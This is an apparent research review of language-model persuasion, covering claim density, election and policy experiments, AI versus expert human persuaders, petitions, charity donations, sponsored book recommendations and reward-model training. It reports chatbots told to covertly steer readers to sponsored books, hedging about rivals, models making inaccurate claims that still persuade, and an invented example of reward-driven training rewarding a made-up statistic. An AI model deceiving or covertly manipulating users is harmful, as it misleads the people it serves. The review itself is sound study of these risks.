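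Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the success of the information prompt to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, and the correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77. That correlation is very uncertain because there were so few prompts (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). Across every combination of model, prompt and training in the experiments, claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect.

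The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, but not the number of claims the model made. An instruction to present facts may also change the length of the replies, their tone, and how much of the conversation is argument rather than questions. Any of these changes could have contributed to the effect.

The extra claims were also less reliable. A model with access to web search rated each claim for accuracy, and overall 81% scored above 50 out of 100. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The information prompt therefore gave people roughly 16 accurate claims per conversation instead of 8, and roughly 10 inaccurate ones instead of 2. With the same prompt, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in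 another. Selecting replies for persuasiveness also reduced accuracy in the open models, but by less.

This doesn't show whether the inaccurate claims helped to persuade anyone. Llama 3.1 was no more persuasive when instructed to make up facts than with the ordinary information prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims, not a cause of persuasion. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two conditions barely differed in accuracy.

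### Facts in election campaigns

Facts also persuaded people in experiments on elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the American election of 2024 and in the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. In the American experiment, as summarised in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by around two to three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, presumably because people had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics.

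Lin and colleagues examined 27 strategies in the conversations, and supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of persuasion. Emotional appeals, answering objections in advance and explicit calls to vote were less common and less persuasive. This part of the evidence has the same weakness as the studies of Kiva and Reddit, because the models chose their strategies during the conversations and may have offered more facts to people who were already interested in them.

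Lin and colleagues also tested the role of facts more directly by forbidding the model to use any, which made it less persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that such a ban could make a model's replies worse in general. This is plausible, since an advocate who can't mention any facts about a candidate's policies will sound evasive. But the ban still shows that the models' usual way of arguing depends on facts, or at least on statements that look like them. Despite instructions to stick to the truth, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, across countries and models.

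### Language models against expert persuaders

If claim density matters so much, language models should have an advantage over people, who can't type 25 facts in nine minutes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the two directly in three studies of political attitudes. (In a fourth study, on donations, the model also did better than its human rivals.)

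Participants in the UK rated one of ten policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Their partner was either a language model or a person, chosen at random, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The models used the information prompt from the 2025 experiments.

The human persuaders had a strong incentive to do well, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The researchers found 87 talented amateurs through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten proposals and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The professional canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

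| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second study alone, and the other leads come from all three studies together. In the first study, the models led the elite debaters by 6.0 points, so coaching narrowed the gap by more than the table shows.

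Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two studies. Even the most persuasive, a coached debater, had an effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 points below that of the models. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

Unlike the models, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the models' lead over them was 6.0 points. As in the 2025 comparison of prompts, warmth and stories gave no advantage over facts, but this result gives less support to the idea that facts are better. The persuaders chose their own approach, so those who used stories may have been good at telling them.

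During coaching, the debaters saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and what the model would have written in their place. They practised against the model in two four-hour sessions. Afterwards they made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

The models' lead disappeared only when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as people. A debater normally wrote 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while a model wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second study, the researchers limited some models to about 55 words per message and made them wait about 92 seconds before replying. Their effect fell by 4.2 points, and the difference from the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

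The chat system favoured the models in some ways. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for an answer. A campaigner with ready-made replies might do better than these persuaders did. The participants were also strangers to their persuaders, and Yang and Kraut's results from Kiva suggest that an existing relationship can matter more than anything in the message.

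In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people rated the same proposals. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This reduced the models' lead to 1.5 points. A conversation with a model can therefore still have a small effect most of a year later. This fits the earlier experiments, where between a third and two fifths of the effect remained after a month.

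### Do the facts persuade, or the number of them?

The constrained models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points each, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only six or seven. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the models' advantage comes from the volume of information.

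However, the comparison with the coached debaters fits this conclusion poorly. If 1.6 extra claims were an increase of 54%, the debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching and between four and five after it. The constrained models made more than twice as many and were no more persuasive. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. Going from 4.6 to 12 is nearly as large an increase on a logarithmic scale, so the constrained models should have led the debaters by about 3.5 points. In a regression, human persuaders also had an advantage of 1.4 points over models that made the same number of claims, although this falls just short of significance. Either a claim is more persuasive when it comes from a person, or the constraint made the models less persuasive in a way that the number of claims doesn't capture.

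Even if the number of claims is what matters, it could increase persuasion in several ways, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. If each claim had a 5% chance of being that argument, 12 claims would include it 46% of the time and 37 claims 85% of the time. People may instead follow a rule of thumb that more arguments mean a stronger case.

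The results on accuracy seem to support the rule of thumb. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and just as strongly with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

A person can think hard about a false claim. Someone who believes that a policy saved £2 billion has a good reason to support it, whether or not the figure is right. Inaccurate claims persuaded people as well as accurate ones did, which shows that people couldn't tell which claims were false. That isn't surprising in a 14-minute chat with no chance to check, and people may still have thought about what the claims said.

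Persistence might help show whether people merely thought less about the models' long messages, since attitudes based on little thought should fade faster. At follow-up, the models' effect had kept about 14% of its size and the human persuaders' effect 5%, which Hackenburg and colleagues note isn't what one would expect if that were the explanation. The evidence is weak, however, because the intervals at follow-up suggest that the models could have kept 3% to 26% of their effect and the human persuaders 0% to 26%.

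A more informative experiment would vary the quality of the arguments but not their number, as Petty and his colleagues did. A model could make 20 claims in every conversation, supporting them with strong evidence for some participants and weak or irrelevant evidence for others. If only the number of claims mattered, both groups would change their minds equally.

### A benchmark that disagrees

Chen and colleagues question whether facts give models any advantage. In August and November 2025, they ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total. The models argued about raising the American minimum wage to $15 or about giving illegal immigrants access to cheaper in-state university fees. The researchers measured whether participants took the model's side afterwards. On the immigration question, all four models in the first experiment were more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds,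 with an average effect of 20.3 points compared with 13.5 for the video. Claude models were the most persuasive overall in both experiments, and Grok 4 was the least.

Half of the conversations used the same information prompt as the 2025 study, and the other half used a plain request to persuade. The table gives each prompt's effect in percentage points.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
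|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok but harms GPT. The harm to GPT is well supported, since GPT-4.1 dropped by 4.4 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and GPT-5 dropped even more. The benefit to Claude and Grok is doubtful, because their August gains were less than one point, smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, and their larger November gains are much more uncertain.

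To find out why, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini look for strategies in samples of the conversations instead of starting from a fixed list. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 for each of the ten strategies that emerged. The researchers compared these ratings with the change in each participant's attitude on a five-point scale:

| Strategy | Change in attitude per rating point |
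|---|---|
| Suggesting an action, such as calling a representative | +0.379 |
| Naming sources, evidence and numbers | +0.007 (not significant) |
| Acknowledging uncertainty and trade-offs | −0.117 |
| Challenging or rebutting the person | −0.334 |

GPT-5 with the plain prompt suggested actions unusually often, which might explain its success. The information prompt could then have made GPT-5 less persuasive by replacing these suggestions. But these figures are correlations, and Chen and colleagues warn that a model may adapt its strategy to how receptive the person is. For example, it may suggest a next step to someone who is starting to agree and rebut someone who objects. That is probably also why explaining how to donate was correlated with donating in Persuasion for Good. Lin and colleagues also found explicit calls to vote among the less persuasive strategies.

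The near-zero figure for evidence conflicts with the results on claim density less than it seems to, because the rating measures how prominent named sources and numbers are, and a conversation can contain twenty checkable claims without naming a source. A claim may persuade people about equally with or without a citation, which would fit with their inability to spot inaccurate claims.

The failure of the information prompt is harder to dismiss, because Chen and colleagues assigned it at random. The prompt made the models cite more evidence, but on average people were no more persuaded. The 2025 study covered 707 political positions and this one only two policies, so the earlier average is the better guide to what usually happens. Still, the advantage of facts seems to depend on the model and on what it would have done without the instruction. An instruction that made the models of early 2025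 more persuasive may do little for later ones.

### Arguing back

All these explanations concern what the model writes. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and a colleague, Jung, on what the person talking to the model writes. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that always argued against their view. Some participants believed they were talking to another person.

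People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They disagreed less openly, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see an AI's position as fixed, so arguing with it seems pointless. Arguing also leads people to new reasons for their original opinion, which they miss if they don't argue.

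Three variations support this account. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, and when they asked participants to try to persuade their partner. It disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer. If people simply trusted an AI's information more, the advantage should have remained in that case too.

This may also help explain the results for the constrained models, which participants rated 7.5 points more human-like than the unconstrained ones. If people argue more with a partner who seems human, short, slow replies could make a model less persuasive by provoking more resistance as well as by containing fewer claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to examine the claims and object to them. Both effects would vary with the number of claims, so counting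 claims alone would make the persuasion seem to come only from information.

Participants in the election experiments of Lin and colleagues knew that an AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Tomaino's results suggest that knowing this could have made them argue less. However, PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which a model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether or not they recognised it as an AI. Evidence can contradict a conspiracy theory, whereas the best time to exercise is largely a matter of taste, so the persuader's identity may matter more when there are few facts to argue about.

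## Can language models get people to give, sign or buy?

Most experiments on political persuasion measure what people say after a conversation, and people can change their answers without giving anything up. Several experiments from 2026 are closer to the Kiva and Reddit studies, because the language model had to get people to sign, donate or choose a product.

### Signing a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, pig farming and child poverty. Participants rated a petition and the organisation behind it, talked to a language model for about seven minutes, and could then sign the petition. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation. A control group talked to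 a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025, with 8,000 participants, and by 19.7 points in March 2026, with 9,950 participants, newer models and different prompts.

The September experiment also measured actions other than signing. The researchers had told the models to get signatures, not money, but participants who had talked about the petition still gave the organisation 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus than the control group, or about 8p. The evidence was weakest for the task that took the most effort, which was clicking a button up to 100 times to raise 3p a click for the organisation. Participants made 2.3 more clicks than the control group, worth about 7p, and the difference was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

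The control group hadn't discussed the petition, so the 19.7 points include any effect of simply spending seven minutes on a petition. A comparison with people who spent the same time reading the organisation's own material would show how much the model's arguments added.

In March, the researchers randomly gave the models one of eight strategies, with about 1,000 participants for each:

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Increase in signing (points) |
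|---|---|---|
| Mega | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to an intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid descriptions | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
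| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact-efficacy information | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

The four strategies with a range must have averaged about 19 points, since the average for all eight was 19.7. With groups of this size, a difference between two strategies has a margin of error of about four points. Mega's lead over implementation intentions could therefore be due to chance, but its lead over issue information probably isn't.

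It is surprising that issue information came last, because this kind of prompt changed opinions most in the 2025 experiments. The good result for implementation intentions fits better with earlier findings, since practical steps correlated with success in Persuasion for Good and in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. Here the researchers chose the strategy at random, and implementation intentions brought 5.0 points more signatures than issue information did. That gap is only slightly larger than the margin of error, so it is modest evidence that implementation intentions work better.

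### Why changed minds and signatures don't go together

Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in September, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in March.

These correlations are very imprecise because there are so few groups. The 95% intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 for September and from −0.60 to 0.79 for March, so a fairly strong relationship could have gone unnoticed. Each group in September had only about 430 people, so chance could shift its signing effect by around five points. Because the correlations compare groups rather than individuals, they also don't show that a person who came to support a petition was no more likely to sign it.

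The comparison of prompts is more convincing. In September, the information prompt about the petition's subject raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. Yet both raised signing by nearly the same amount, 12 and 13 points. How much participants felt they had learned also correlated strongly with the effect on support (0.87 and 0.85), but not with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

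A likely reason is that support rose mainly among people who hadn't favoured the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Somebody who already wants to protect trees doesn't need more facts about them, but may never fill in a form unless someone asks. Political scientists call prompting supporters to act mobilisation, and distinguish it from persuasion. So the 19.7 points don't mean that a fifth of participants signed something they had disagreed with ten minutes earlier.

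This also limits what a fundraiser can learn from the attitude experiments. Packing a conversation with claims may be the best way to persuade a sceptic but work poorly for getting a sympathiser to act.

### Giving to Save the Children

In the last of the four contests between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant had a typed conversation of about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, without being told which. The canvassers, who earned £140 an hour, came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

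Claude was told to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves (impact-efficacy information). This strategy had been middling for petitions.

Compared with a control group that had chatted about something else, Claude raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. On average, people gave 14.7p more after talking to Claude than after talking to a canvasser (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). This was partly because the share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher, and partly because those who gave donated about 13p more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the model as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the 14.7p difference, because the canvassers' own effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points.

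Typing probably suited Claude better than it suited professional fundraisers. The donation study didn't test Claude writing as briefly and slowly as a person, so it can't show whether Claude's lead would disappear under those limits, as the lead on attitudes did.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and another chance to donate. Neither those who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. This matters less to a charity than a fading change of opinion does to a political campaign, because the charity keeps the money from the first donation. But there is no sign that a single conversation turned people into regular donors.

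### Comparing the mechanisms with Kiva's strategies

After the conversation, participants answered two questions about each of seven mechanisms that might have led them to give. The mechanisms were the seven separate strategies from the petition experiment. Several have names similar to those of the strategies that Yang and colleagues labelled on Kiva, but the strategies themselves sometimes differ.

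| Mechanism | Nearest Kiva strategy | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Emotion | Well: both use strong feeling to make people care |
| Impact-efficacy information | Impact | Fairly well, but a Kiva writer can describe a hoped-for benefit without evidence |
| Issue information | Concreteness | Loosely: the facts concern a social problem, not one borrower |
| Commitment escalation | Commitment | Loosely: the reader makes the commitment, not the writer |
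| Identity labelling | Social identity | Loosely: it appeals to the reader's self-image, not to a shared group |
| Anticipated regret | Emotion | Loosely: the feeling is about the reader's own future |
| Implementation intentions | None | – |

The difference is greatest for commitment. A model that escalates commitment gets the reader to agree first that children matter, then that she would like to help, and then that she will. This sequence is closer to Cialdini's original principle than to a Kiva writer's "I loaned to her already". The slightly negative coefficient for commitment on Kiva is therefore weak evidence about whether the technique works.

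Identity differs in a similar way. A chatbot doesn't belong to a lending team, but it can tell a person that she seems like someone who acts on her beliefs. Scarcity, the Kiva strategy with the clearest negative coefficient, has no counterpart among the seven mechanisms.

Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on every mechanism. The largest leads, on a 100-point scale, were for implementation intentions (15.0 points) and commitment escalation (12.6), followed by impact-efficacy information (10.3). This order is odd, since impact-efficacy information was the only strategy in Claude's instructions. Perhaps Claude helped people make plans and pledges without being told to. But, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, people who have just given more money may also rate their partner higher on everything. Labelling the strategies in the transcripts would be a better test than asking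 the donors.

### Choosing a book

People who ask a chatbot to recommend a novel may not expect it to promote particular books. The experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested how far a chatbot could exploit this. The researchers had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, and randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five models.

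The last column of the table measures whether people noticed the promotion. Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the column gives the average share of those books that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion count as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
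| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored option 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a neutral chatbot made no clear difference to the share of sponsored choices, but the share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. The result was similar for all five models.

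Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any steering, but those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured. Instructing the chatbot to hide its persuasion lowered detection from 17.9% to 9.5%, but also reduced its influence by about 20 points.

The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. They may still have an effect, because the data are compatible with a reduction of about 12 points. The researchers also ran the version with labels in February 2026, about three weeks after the version without them, so small differences between the two groups of participants could have affected the comparison. The detection figure of 35.1% is also hard to interpret, because participants were asked about bias, and those who saw a "Sponsored" label might not have considered an openly labelled promotion biased.

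Participants had little at stake. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take $1 instead, and roughly two thirds took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The chatbot mostly influenced people's choices when they weren't very keen on any of the books. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the others, so they don't seem to have been less satisfied with it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had used the persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points among those who had used an ordinary search. These results don't show that a chatbot could persuade people to spend $500, or to buy something they hadn't been looking for.

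### Praise for one book, caveats for the rest

The researchers labelled 11 tactics in the chatbot's descriptions of books. With the plain instruction to persuade, the main differences were these:

- Praise, such as superlatives and emotional language, was 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books.
- Links to the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common for sponsored books.
- Unverifiable claims about a book's success or importance were 43 points more common for sponsored books.
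- Appeals to popularity were 33 points more common for sponsored books.
- Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for the other books.
- Flat descriptions that gave no reason to read the book were 42 points more common for the other books.

Outright false claims were rare, only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

Praise didn't predict which conversations ended with a sponsored choice, probably because almost all of them contained it. Caveats were the best predictor. When a chatbot hedged about all the other books and never about the sponsored ones, the person was 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book than when it treated the books alike. Flat descriptions of the alternatives came next, at 18.9 points, followed by links to the reader's tastes, at 11.8. As on Kiva, these are correlations. For example, the model may have hedged more when a reader had already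 said what she disliked.

Lists of strategies for requests don't include anything like adding caveats about rivals. Rosa's supporters on Kiva can describe only her loan, and other writers make the case for other borrowers. A shopping chatbot describes every option, so it can promote one without exaggerating its merits by describing the others with less enthusiasm and in fewer words. In the persuasive condition, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. A reader who sees only her own conversation is unlikely to notice what the chatbot left out about the other books.

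### Appeals that a model writes for someone else

On crowdfunding sites, a language model is more likely to help write the request than to talk to the donor, and its advantage over people seems much smaller in that role. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed Americans six short social media posts, each asking for money for a different cancer charity, and let them divide a bonus of 10 cents between the charities and themselves. Participants didn't know that GPT-4.5 had written half of the posts and people had written the rest.

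In the first experiment, with 658 participants, the human writers were 16 students and graduates trained in behavioural science. The average GPT-4.5 post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post 12.7%, a difference of about a seventh of a cent. In the second, with 642 participants, the human writers were members of the public competing for $10 prizes. The model's posts averaged 13.3% and the human posts 10.5%. Because participants saw all six posts on one page, the experiments mainly show how people divide money between competing appeals. They don't show that a charity would receive more in total if it switched to AI.

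Tailoring the posts to a reader's age, sex, politics and religion made no clear difference to donations in the first experiment but increased them in the second, where readers donated 13.7% of the bonus after tailored posts and 11.1% after general ones. In both experiments, posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse than correctly tailored ones.

GPT-4.5's posts used longer words, more moral language and a more positive tone than the human posts. Caffier and colleagues don't claim these differences explain the donations. The small lead would also fit the idea that a model's main advantage is how much it can write, because a 280-character post has little room for facts.

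Longer pitches may leave more room for improvement. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Unlock Crowdfunding Success for Small Businesses*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a statistical model on 11,274 campaigns on the donation site GoFundMe to predict whether a campaign would receive any money. It was right 81% of the time. They then had GPT-4 rewrite 500 descriptions to thank donors, explain why the need was urgent and mention that matching grants were available. The predicted chance of funding rose from 33.2% to 45.1%. In a separate test with 16 of the campaigns, 83% of evaluators preferred the rewritten text.

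No one tested these rewrites with real donations. The statistical model associated gratitude, urgency and matching grants with success, and GPT-4 then added those features, so a higher prediction was almost guaranteed. Shaikh and colleagues' edited loan requests had the same weakness. Businesses that thank donors and explain their needs may succeed partly because their owners put more work into the whole campaign, and a rewrite doesn't add that work.

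### What happened on Change.org

A more realistic test comes from the petition site Change.org, which in 2023 added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access ten weeks before those in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) compared how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same period. Any trend that affected all four countries equally, such as a busy season for petitions, cancels out.

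The tool lengthened the typical petition from 110 words to about 165 and made its vocabulary more varied and difficult. It also made petitions more alike. In a separate test, people rated petitions from writers with access to the tool as much better written and more persuasive.

However, the petitions did not do better. Corpus and colleagues had chosen in advance to measure mainly the share that attracted a comment within 30 days. That share fell by 1.1 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 points (95% interval 1.55 to 7.74). This is good evidence that the tool didn't help much, though the evidence that it did harm is weaker.

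Corpus and colleagues also looked at people who wrote one petition before the tool was available and another after. The share of their petitions with an early comment fell from 30% to 25%. But the share also fell significantly among people who had the tool for both petitions, so the decline may be due more to writing a second petition than to AI.

Three things could explain why more persuasive text attracted no more support. The drafts may have lacked substance; titles became less specific once writers had the tool. Readers may have recognised the AI style and trusted the text less, although the site didn't tell them about AI. Writers may also have felt less attached to a text they hadn't written and shared it less. This is plausible because petitions get most of their signatures through sharing outside the site, but the researchers had no data on sharing.

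Before the tool was introduced, petitions with better writing tended to do better, but afterwards this relationship weakened or reversed. This suggests that good writing had partly been a sign of something else, perhaps that the writer cared enough to work on the petition and share it widely. A tool that produces good writing in seconds would break that link. Similarly, strategies associated with success in requests for loans and pizzas may lose their value once anyone can add them with a tool.

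The petition experiments with chatbots don't contradict this. Every participant spent several minutes on a petition because the researchers paid them to take part, whereas people on Change.org first have to choose to read a petition.

### When people know that AI was involved

Participants in the charity experiments didn't know who had written the posts. Caffier and colleagues warn that the model's small lead might disappear if people knew which posts it had written, since other studies have found that people value advice and emotional support less once they learn that they came from a language model.

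Some field evidence comes from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which has required creators to disclose their use of AI since August 2023 (*Introducing Our AI Policy*). *Will Your AI Turn Backers Away* (Singhal, Kim and Yoon, 2025) found that projects that disclosed AI use raised less money, mainly because fewer people backed them. The difference was smaller when the description was subjective and easy to read, and larger for technology projects.

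This doesn't necessarily mean backers object to AI-written pitches. Kickstarter's policy covers projects that incorporate or build AI, so backers may object to AI in the product. Creators who use AI may also propose different projects from those who don't.

The Kickstarter penalty and the weak effect of the "Sponsored" labels on books are compatible, because people learn different things from the two kinds of disclosure. Someone who learns that AI made a project's artwork may conclude that there is less human work to pay for. A "Sponsored" label shows that somebody wants to sell a book, but it doesn't make the book, or the reasons the chatbot gives for reading it, any worse.

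## What happens when a language model is trained on what persuades?

The chatbots that promoted books and raised donations followed written instructions. A developer can also train a model on records of what has persuaded people before, such as the Kiva messages and their lender counts. The 2019 network of Yang and colleagues both labelled strategies and predicted those counts, so anyone could use it to rank versions of a message by predicted lender count. A model that scores texts by how persuasive they are expected to be is called a reward model.

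The 2019 network's scores would be a poor training signal for a language model, because its predictions were rough and probably depended partly on facts about the borrower, such as membership of a women's group. A model trained to write high-scoring messages could learn to mention a women's group that doesn't exist.

### From scores to replies

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot whether Amina, who sells bread, will repay her loan. The chatbot drafts three replies, and a reward model predicts how likely the reader is to lend after reading each one. The numbers in this example are invented.

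| Draft | True? | Predicted chance of lending |
|---|---|---|
| "She has repaid two earlier loans." | Yes | 24% |
| "She needs flour, and the loan expires in two days." | Yes | 20% |
| "Bakers in her town repay 99% of their loans." | No, the chatbot made it up | 31% |

The simplest way to use these scores is to send the reader the highest-scoring draft, which is the false one. This is called best-of-n selection, here with n = 3. The reward model learned only from texts and outcomes, so its score doesn't depend on whether the 99% figure is true.

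Unlike selection, reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, so that it writes high-scoring replies more often. One common method compares each draft's score with the group's average, which is 25% here. The first two drafts are 1 and 5 points below average and the third is 6 points above, so training makes the third more likely and the other two less likely. (The method also divides these differences by their spread.) Over thousands of conversations, the chatbot would develop a habit of making up statistics.

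Selection is weaker than reinforcement learning. If a chatbot would write a certain reply once in a thousand attempts, choosing among 12 drafts can raise that chance to at most 12 in a thousand. Repeated rounds of reinforcement learning have no such limit.

### Training on real people's reactions

Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model for their 2025 experiments on political opinions. They used 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, each with the person's opinion before and after. They cut the conversations off at different turns and trained GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. In the later experiments, the persuading model drafted several replies to each message, 12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

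The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They predicted each person's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue and personal details such as age and political party. Then they kept the quarter of conversations in which opinion had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained the model on 9,270 of them.

The table shows the persuasive effect, in percentage points, for two open models, whose weights (adjustable values) anyone can download and modify. The smaller model has 8 billion weights and the larger has 405 billion.

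| Model | No persuasion training | Fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

The reward model made the small model 51% more persuasive and the large one 28%. Fine-tuning added only 0.26 points on average, which could be due to chance. Fine-tuning probably added so little because people whose opinions change by an unusually large amount are often unusually persuadable, so imitating what the model said to them gains little. The reward model partly avoids this problem by comparing drafts meant for the same person.

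With the reward model, the small model was about as persuasive as GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. They may be right, but the reward model that chose the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, which is much bigger. Someone copying the method would also need tens of thousands of conversations in which changes of opinion had been measured.

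Commercial models gained much less. Selection made no difference to them in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, so the reward model has little variation to select from.

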